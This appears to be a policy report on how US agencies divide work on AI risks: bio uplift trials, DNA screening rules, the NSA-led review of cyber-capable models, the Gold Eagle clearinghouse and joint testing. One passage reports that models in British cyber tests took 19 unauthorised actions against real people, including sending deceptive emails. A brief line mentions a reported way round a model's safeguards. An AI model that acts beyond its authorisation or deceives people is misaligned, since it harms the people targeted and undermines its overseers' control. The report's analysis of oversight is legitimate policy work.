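*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill directly. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks were harmless but resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

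The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Chance could explain that gap too. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

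The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. If 6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that AI had doubled the rate. Models have also improved a lot since then, and someone with a biology degree might get more out of them than a beginner.

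Developers have meanwhile become more cautious. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological capability to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability beforehand. Each company decides this for its own products, and no agency has to confirm its decisions.

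Skill may not be the main thing holding attackers back. A biosecurity workshop summary by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, found no good explanation for why terrorists and armies have so rarely used biological agents when the technical barriers seem low. If attackers mostly lack motive, AI help would add less to the risk than many people fear. But 144 of the 153 participants in the novice trial could not finish the core tasks, so the barriers are still high, at least for beginners, and a model that lowered them would matter.

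### Screening DNA orders

A pathogen designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can check what the sequence is and who is ordering it.

HHS published the first federal guidance on this in 2010, and suppliers were free to ignore it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how the guidance became a requirement. HHS revised its advice in 2023, and Biden's order on AI led to a rule for anyone with federal research money. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued that rule in April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. (ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is HHS's preparedness office.)

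On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which told the science office to revise or replace the framework by August. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

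- verify their customers;
- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through a screener that NIST has verified;
- report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners by trying to get past them. The screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

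This system is much stronger than the old one, in which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. Its biggest gap is that private laboratories and individuals without federal money can still buy from anyone, so a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, reports other gaps that scientists found. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could split an order into pieces below the 50-unit limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, and that there are ways to alter a pathogen without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change but worried that NIST has a lot to do quickly and no guaranteed funding.

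Only Congress can close the biggest gap, by making screening compulsory. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for such a law, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI helped to organise the letter. Both chambers have bipartisan bills. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argued that a universal rule would help responsible companies, because suppliers that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thought the same incentive could spread screening abroad without a treaty, but warned that industry might gain too much influence over the rules.

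The choice of law would also help decide which agency owns this step. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) suggested that Congress clarify the existing statutes on dangerous pathogens, which HHS and the Agriculture Department administer. NTI would rather have the Commerce Department write binding rules and NIST test the screeners. That would complete a shift already under way away from HHS, which wrote the first guidance but under the new policy is mainly a funder that can punish violations.

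### Overseeing laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register with the CDC or the Agriculture Department before they handle any microbe or toxin on its list. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* found no other overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties. An AI-designed pathogen that differed enough from everything on the list might fall outside the program until officials added it.

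Most other controls depend on research funding. Trump's May 2025 order also called for new limits on risky experiments, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set them 14 months later. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. If a project might meet that definition, a single federal review body must examine it before an agency funds it.

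The policy replaced rules that relied partly on lists of pathogens, and it defines the research it covers by what an experiment could produce. That suits AI-designed organisms, which may not be on any list. But the policy doesn't ban purely computational work, even the design of a new pathogen, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to use federal money to make what was designed. The White House science office is to bring agencies together to monitor biology and AI, and Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the administration chose monitoring over banning AI in hazardous projects.

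Drawing the line there is defensible because the same computer models help to design medicines. But it means relying more on DNA screening and laboratory oversight, both of which are weak outside federally funded work. According to the policy, stopping dangerous research everywhere would take a new statute. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy.

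The NIH must put much of this into practice, since it is the largest public funder of medical research. It said in a 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it was working with other agencies to do so. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. A suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded research, in place since the 2025 order, continues until the new reviews are ready.

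### Detection, vaccines and investigation

If prevention fails, a doctor or laboratory will probably be the first to notice an outbreak. State laws require them to report certain diseases to health departments, which share the data with the CDC, mostly voluntarily. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) wrote that COVID-19 showed that health systems were built to document cases rather than give early warning. They wanted Congress to set legal requirements for a national monitoring system, including sewage testing and genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens.

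An opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026) complained that some CDC databases had stopped and questioned whether the cuts had left the country vulnerable. The Department of Homeland Security also works on detection, and its officials said that new technology was forcing them to rethink their approach (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*).

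ASPR leads on vaccines and drugs for emergencies. One of its main funding sources is Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004 to buy countermeasures that have few ordinary customers. But HHS can use BioShield's reserve fund only against agents that the Secretary of Homeland Security has formally declared a material threat. This made sense for anthrax and smallpox, but a new pathogen would have no such declaration, so HHS would need another department's decision before it could use the fund. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* recommended that Congress remove the restriction.

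The Defense Department develops countermeasures for troops and studies enemy weapons. Robert Kadlec, who ran ASPR during Trump's first term, now oversees the Pentagon's policy on chemical and biological defence. In March 2026, he gave the main speech at the launch of a framework for deterring biological weapons (Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*).

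Developing a biological weapon is a federal crime, and the FBI investigates it, but it is often hard to show that an outbreak was deliberate. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues wanted the government to create a permanent service from FELIX, an intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering. They also wanted tools that could recognise organisms designed largely by AI.

### The missing channel between companies and government

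Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, warned in July 2026 that biosecurity was less prepared than cybersecurity for a case like Claude Mythos Preview. Companies and agencies have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks for years because those attacks are common. Biological attacks are rare, and AI companies and the government have no established channel for sharing information about them. Much of what the government knows about who wants biological weapons is classified, while the companies can see what people ask their models.

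Export law makes this worse because a company that shares a finding that could help someone build a weapon may break the rules on sensitive information, so staying silent can be safer. Trust is also low. Hersman described how the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 and let it restore them 18 days later, with both sides improvising the process.

She proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, starting with biology, where security-cleared staff from companies and agencies would share intelligence and test models. Companies would supply suspicious patterns of use and findings about their models, but not identifiable user logs. Agencies could not use the information to punish them. The centre resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but it would also give companies secret intelligence. Her partners would include the NSA, the CIA and CAISI. She didn't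 mention HHS, which would be a serious omission because HHS would have to prepare the vaccines and hospitals for a biological threat.

The government has begun to respond. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. It also cited a Politico report of a new initiative involving the White House cyber office and a senior HHS official. In November the screening policy created a direct way to report suspicious DNA orders to the FBI. These steps are useful, but briefings depend on goodwill, and a DNA order comes late in the process. A developer that discovers a dangerous biological ability in its model still has no standing channel for reporting it.

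Raj Panjabi argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that the country also needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. Without them, an agency could receive a good warning and still have to debate whether it was serious enough to act on.

### Who should lead

Until 2025 the White House did much of the coordination of these steps. About 30 people there worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarised a *Washington Post* investigation. Trump's administration cut the team, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. It also closed the White House pandemic office, then reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

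HHS, proposed as the lead agency in 2024, has the best legal claim to the role and most of the relevant scientists. A 2006 law puts its secretary in charge of the federal public health and medical response to emergencies. Sherwood-Randall, who was Biden's homeland security adviser, and her coauthors recommended a dedicated HHS biosecurity team to coordinate work across the government.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has little standing in AI policy. Horizon's guide to AI security in the government covers eleven parts of it, including the State Department and the federal personnel office, but not HHS. HHS also can't gather intelligence or arrest anyone. It funds some of the research it would have to police through the NIH, and a similar conflict led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission.

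People who see biological risk mainly as a security problem want a security official to lead. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* noted that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It urged Trump to put the national security adviser in charge of biodefence, with more staff, and to strengthen the FBI's ability to trace attacks. A security lead could see secret intelligence and get the Defense Department's attention. However, in mid-2026 the adviser, Marco Rubio, was also Secretary of State. Security officials might also give less attention to natural epidemics, although COVID-19 killed at least seven million people and the defences against epidemics and attacks are largely the same.

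A third group of proposals would create a new office or agency. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, proposed a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House. It would bring together the many agencies that promote, regulate and protect the industry. This could stop them from working against each other, but an office whose main aim was to beat China in biotechnology might be unwilling to slow a risky product. Proposals in The Republic of Agora (2026) focused more on defence and included a White House biopreparedness office that could shape agencies' budgets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that Greg Koblentz and other scientists had called for a new agency for biosafety and biosecurity.

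Power over budgets would help a coordinator, who could otherwise only ask agencies to act. A legal mandate isn't enough to keep an office open, since the White House shut the pandemic office for a time even though Congress had created it by statute in 2022. A new agency would be harder to close, but it would need years to build and would have to take experts from the CDC and the NIH.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also proposed making biotechnology a critical infrastructure sector, with Homeland Security, the Defense Department and HHS as joint sector agencies. Each could contribute, but sharing the lead among them could easily repeat the present problem, in which every department has part of the job.

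HHS still looks like the best choice to lead on preparation and medical response, because it would do most of that work under any arrangement. The FBI could lead the investigation, much as it does after a cyberattack, and a restored White House team could settle disputes. To prepare in time, HHS would need to know what CAISI and the developers find in their tests, but no published order currently requires anyone to share those findings with it.

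## Defence and cyber: the NSA, CISA and Treasury

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed partly in response to Claude Mythos Preview, names who judges the cyberattack risks of new models and who organises the defence. No current public order does this for biological weapons.

### How Mythos led to an order

Anthropic's Mythos model created a lot of urgent work that no agency clearly owned. Anthropic shared the model with other companies through Project Glasswing, and in the project's first month these partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), a brief from a security think tank. Someone had to confirm each flaw, tell the software's maintainers, and get a patch installed before attackers had a similar model.

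Officials improvised at first. The NSA and CAISI were among the agencies that got Mythos before CISA, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model even though its parent department had blacklisted Anthropic. On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the government's use of Mythos with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

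In May the administration was still debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee evaluations, according to Defense One (2026). Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. He was arguing for the NSA to use the models rather than evaluate them, but the order later gave the agency a large role in both.

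An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review each model. Trump rejected it because he thought it would hold back innovation. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

### What the order assigns

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It divides the work as follows:

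| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA together | Wiles, through the national cyber director; the White House science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
| Decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | The national cyber director; the science adviser; CISA's director; others in the Defense Department as appropriate |
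| Design the voluntary scheme for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA together | The same people as for the benchmark |
| Form the vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | The national cyber director; NSA; CISA |
| Issue cyber defence directives to civilian agencies | Homeland Security, through CISA | The White House budget office; the national security adviser; the national cyber director |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. This one is classified, so outsiders don't know the tasks or the score that makes a model "covered".

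The NSA's director has the most important job, because the director helps decide which models are covered, and early access applies only to those. The wording is somewhat unclear about how much the director decides alone. Three agencies are to build the benchmark and determine the threshold, but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. That could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model is covered, or both. The Federation of American Scientists took it to mean both.

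Treasury helps build the benchmark and NIST advises on it, but the director doesn't have to consult either of them about a particular model. CAISI is part of NIST, so it can comment on the benchmark's design but has no formal role in the result. The order doesn't name CAISI. "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore," Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne told Axios. A White House spokesperson replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

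Leaving out HHS made sense in an order about hacking. Leaving out the Bureau of Industry and Security caused trouble within two weeks.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and plans to share it with banks and software companies on 1 October. The developer can first ask the government whether the model is covered. The NSA's director decides after reviewing the benchmark results and consulting the other officials. The developer may not learn how close the model came to the threshold, because the agencies are only required to share their assessments "as appropriate".

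If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the banks get it, so from 1 September at the earliest. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that officials had asked companies for models as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies would review the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and even the developer's employees would have limited access. The limit on employees could matter a good deal, because companies often use new models internally for months before anyone outside sees them.

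The developer and the government would also choose the "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model before the public. The partners could then search their own systems for flaws and send their findings to the clearinghouse. CISA would direct civilian agencies to install urgent patches. It would also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

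The order has no rule for cases where officials find a serious problem or haven't finished after 30 days. The Brennan Center pointed out that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, but would risk legal and financial retaliation.

On 12 June, the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls that cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Another company had apparently warned officials about a way round the models' safeguards, and the agencies had not yet built the benchmark.

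The next large releases went more smoothly. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both got what Axios called "nods" from the government before releasing their newest models widely. The White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Companies that had watched the June dispute might still treat a nod as much the same as an approval.

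Trump probably couldn't have made the process compulsory by executive order. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck argued that no national security law clearly lets the government force a developer to hand over a model. Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand test results, which is less than demanding access to the model.

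### The August framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the early-access scheme. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reported that the benchmark seemed to be late, but the White House later said the framework had been ready on time. On 4 August officials described the framework to a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and told them the government would not publish it.

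The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that weren't at the briefing may stay out of the framework because they know too little about it.

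It also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nolan noted that these include the models Washington worries about most, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary preview would probably have done little about these models, since a Chinese company has no reason to give the NSA a month's access to an unreleased model. But American agencies could still run the benchmark on a Chinese model after its release and warn defenders about the result. CAISI has published evaluations of DeepSeek's models, so such work doesn't require the developer's consent.

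### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. Treasury houses it, with support from the Defense Department and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Someone who finds a flaw with the help of AI can report it to Gold Eagle, which checks whether the flaw is real and whether anyone has already reported it. A report that qualifies becomes a case in VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and that CISA was already using to coordinate disclosure. Analysts then work with the software's maker on a patch and a date for making the flaw public. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, and at its launch the administration hadn't specified who would run it day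 to day, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted.

In July the White House (2026) promised "unprecedented" coordination that would reduce duplicate scanning and send defenders a ranked list of what to fix. A month later a CISA fact sheet described a narrower plan, closer to a sorting system for VINCE. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), users should keep reporting ordinary vulnerabilities, found without AI, directly to VINCE.

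Patching may now be harder than sorting reports. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that organisations using Mythos and similar models had become much better at telling real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. But the security company Mandiant found in March that patches came out an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit. Many open-source projects rely on volunteers, who can't write patches faster just because more reports arrive. A commentator in ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026) warned that Gold Eagle could deliver reports faster without speeding up the patches.

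The government could help more by advising people which patches to install first, because it knows which foreign groups are attacking which industries. CISA did some of this for federal agencies after the order, with a directive that encouraged them to rank flaws by real risk and by how easily attackers could exploit them. Lorenc thought similar advice for everyone else would be valuable.

Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure who runs Luta Security, doubted that Carnegie Mellon had the money for enough analysts. She thought reports could wait for weeks or months. A large store of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers, who could break into one database instead of attacking a thousand projects.

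Companies also worry about the law. A 2015 statute protects them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A White House official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress didn't renew the statute. FDD wanted new protections specifically for AI-related vulnerabilities.

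### The NSA's role by December

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly, "We want access to all the models". He didn't say which developers were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). "Access" could mean testing a model for danger or using it for the agency's own work.

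In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA had examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and had occasionally slowed them down. It also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which VandeHei compared to "a secret regulatory regime". He didn't name the models, and the NSA disputes part of his account. Apart from the dispute in June, there is little public evidence to check it against. If he is right, the government has gone well beyond an order that expressly avoids compulsory approval.

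His main example was encryption, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secret. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems whose solutions could help break it. The administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared China might steal it. In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to newer encryption. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat, and the weaknesses don't affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

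The NSA denied that it was slowing AI down, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their work on cryptography. The denial could be true even if the NSA made such a request, if it regards cryptography research as separate from AI progress in general.

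Apart from the disputed pause, this is close to what O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024. The developers reported a dangerous capability privately, officials had months to prepare, and the public warning came with advice on what to do. The process worked without a formal coordinator, probably because only three companies were involved and the NSA was the obvious agency to call. A university mathematician with the same result might not have known whom to tell. Defenders still have most of their work to do, because every bank and hospital that relies on the older encryption has to replace it.

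### Whether an intelligence agency should judge models

The main argument for the NSA is its skill. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the best models and deal with an encryption crisis. Its staff know how real attacks on protected networks work, and much of what they know is secret. A benchmark based on that knowledge could test for things that a public benchmark can't, and developers would find it harder to tune a model to the test. The agency can also move quickly, as its early use of Mythos showed.

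According to Horizon, OpenAI preferred a civilian evaluator and wanted the government to keep CAISI's testing and give CAISI a more central role. CAISI's existing ties to the developers support that case. OpenAI has an interest in this outcome, since it would presumably rather deal with a small office that can't punish it. But people with quite different interests reached a similar conclusion, including Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who wanted oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

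In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the NSA's skill but asks that CAISI keep testing alongside it and publish where possible, because outside researchers and companies build on CAISI's findings. Without publication, outsiders can't judge whether the tests are any good, a complaint Aya Ibrahim made about the August framework in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

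Britain's experience suggests that civilians can seriously test AI models' hacking ability. In July its AI Security Institute ran cyber tests on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It then disclosed that the models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. The tests went badly wrong, but other testers could learn from the mistake because the institute published it. The public might never hear about a similar failure inside the NSA.

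The NSA also has a conflict of interest that a civilian tester would not have. It looks for flaws in foreign networks, and a flaw is more useful to it while unpatched. In 2017 criminals used a leaked NSA hacking tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. The tool exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly known about for years before Microsoft fixed it. With a model like Mythos, the NSA must choose more often between reporting a flaw and keeping it secret, because the model can find many flaws that are useful for both defence and attack. Defense One cited a *New York Times* report that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

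The Defense Department is one of the government's largest users of AI. DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) that the NSA wants models to help its analysts search huge collections of data. Cyber Command, which has the same director, is adopting AI for its own operations, so the director judges products that both organisations want to use.

The department can also be in conflict with a company whose models the NSA judges. In February, it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute with the company over limits on the military's use of Claude. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, but put the ruling on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal. No public evidence shows that the dispute has affected a decision on a covered model, but Anthropic would find it hard to tell because the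 benchmark is secret.

A classified assessment of a model may be of little use to civilian defenders. A hospital's IT staff rarely have security clearances, and they need to know what to patch rather than how a model scored. The order requires CISA to turn the NSA's knowledge into advice that civilian defenders can use.

Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan for independent assessors, security-cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation compared this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The extra step would take time from a review that lasts only 30 days, but the federally funded research centres the federation has in mind already have secure buildings and suitable staff. The centres would be less independent of the NSA than of AI companies, because the Defense Department would choose them and already pays them for other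 work.

The federation also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company could then find out whether it qualified, and a small software firm could see whether officials were favouring its larger rivals. This looks like the easier reform to adopt, since publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts the administration's approach with Biden's "top-down" regulation. The administration wants to work with companies and get the best and safest technology into use quickly. This explains why the scheme is voluntary, but not why an intelligence agency should be the judge or why the framework has to stay secret. Even VandeHei, who thought the government's handling of encryption was smart, couldn't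 say why it hid the heavier scrutiny.

Congress hasn't settled the question, and the division isn't along party lines. Trahan and Senator Mark Warner are both Democrats, but Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make NSA review compulsory and penalize companies that refuse.

### Why Treasury rose and CISA lost ground

Before Mythos, CISA had the best claim to lead on vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of making people aware of them. CISA also had years of working relationships with software companies and researchers. Moussouris rejected Treasury's claim because it had "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Stamos wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead of creating anything new.

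Treasury had some relevant experience. One of its offices shares cyber threat information with banks and coordinates the response to attacks on them, and large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But banking is only one of 16 infrastructure sectors, and Treasury has no comparable experience with power plants or hospitals. The commentator in ClearanceJobs thought Treasury's lead role showed that the administration saw the problem mainly as a risk to the economy.

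In April Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of large AI and technology companies about the security of their models. Bessent called Mythos a "step function change" and reportedly pushed for faster action on infrastructure well beyond finance. CISA had nobody of comparable rank to argue for it because it had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office.

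Losing about a third of its staff also weakened CISA's claim. The Brennan Center added that nearly all of CISA's senior career officials had been forced out and that the White House wanted to cut the agency's budget by another $700 million. The Center thought the order was meant to have Treasury fill the resulting leadership gap. The NSA's leadership was also purged in 2025, but the agency largely escaped the staff cuts, and it received the order's most technical job.

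Neither legal duties nor expertise fully explains which agency got which role. The NSA had both expertise and staff. CISA had expertise and a legal duty but was short of people, and Treasury had narrower expertise and an energetic secretary. Bessent's influence and CISA's weakness both favoured Treasury, so it is hard to tell from one case which mattered more.

The daily work has since moved back towards the specialists. Gold Eagle formally belongs to Treasury, but it feeds a platform that CISA already used, and CISA wrote the public guidance on how to report a flaw. CISA's staffing is therefore a problem for Treasury's project too. In October, DiMolfetta reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's response to vulnerabilities, was leaving after nearly six years (*CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, 2026). In November, CISA's acting chief told senior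 leaders to weigh every decision against a new set of priorities, including partnerships and risk assessments (Geller, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, 2026). If Bessent left or lost interest, Treasury would have less reason to keep the clearinghouse, and CISA would need enough staff to take it over.

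## The shared testing centre and White House coordination

The Energy Department, HHS and the cyber agencies each have only part of the knowledge the government needs to judge a new model. The government brings their work together in two main ways. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, chairs a taskforce in which staff from several agencies test models together. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials above the departments, has coordinated AI policy for Trump since October 2026.

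### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce on 20 November 2024, 27 days after Biden signed Memorandum 25. The table below lists the founding members NIST named in the announcement. The last column is based on each member's ordinary work.

| Department | Founding members | What they can contribute |
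|---|---|---|
| Commerce | CAISI, as chair | Contacts with developers and experience of testing frontier models |
| Defense | The NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Knowledge of real cyberattacks and of military uses of AI |
| Energy | The department and ten national laboratories | Weapons scientists, classified facilities and supercomputers |
| Homeland Security | The department, including CISA | Knowledge of weak points in infrastructure |
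| HHS | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Biology and medicine |

The members planned to develop new tests, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises together. This work would cover nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Model autonomy wasn't on the list, although the list ended with "and more".

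Joint testing makes sense because few offices have all the skills a good test requires. CAISI's engineers know how to get a model to perform at its best, which takes practice. A clumsy test can make a capable model look harmless. A biologist at a weapons laboratory is more likely to notice that a step in the model's answer would fail in practice. A test written by either alone could easily understate or overstate the danger.

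Sharing methods also has a drawback, because a benchmark that every agency relies on can lead to the common-mode errors Sagan described. The members would be better protected if they worked together on some tests and kept a few of their own.

The NIH is a slightly odd choice as the only founding member from HHS, because it mainly funds and carries out research, while other parts of the department would respond to an outbreak. TRAINS gives HHS an informal way to hear about dangerous biological results, provided NIH staff are allowed to pass them on and remember to do so.

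By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. NIST didn't name them, so it's hard to tell whether the CDC, HHS's preparedness office or the FBI has joined. The growth is still a good sign, because agencies don't usually lend staff to a taskforce they consider useless. Most of it must have happened under Trump, since Biden left office two months after the launch.

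There is much less evidence about TRAINS's results. CAISI has published evaluations under its own name, but about 18 months after the launch the taskforce's official page still listed no joint risk assessment, benchmark or exercise. Much of the work may be secret, since several members handle classified information, so outsiders can't tell whether TRAINS does much testing or mainly holds meetings.

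The chair can't give the members orders. Each member lends people and equipment, and a laboratory can keep its best biologist if it needs that person for another project. TRAINS can continue without Memorandum 25, since agencies are free to cooperate. But the 30-day rule for sending test results to CAISI ended with the memorandum, so a member that withholds its results no longer breaks a public rule.

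TRAINS also has a narrower job than the working groups O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024. It tests for many kinds of risk but has no public role in what happens after a worrying result.

### CAISI's names, mandate and independence

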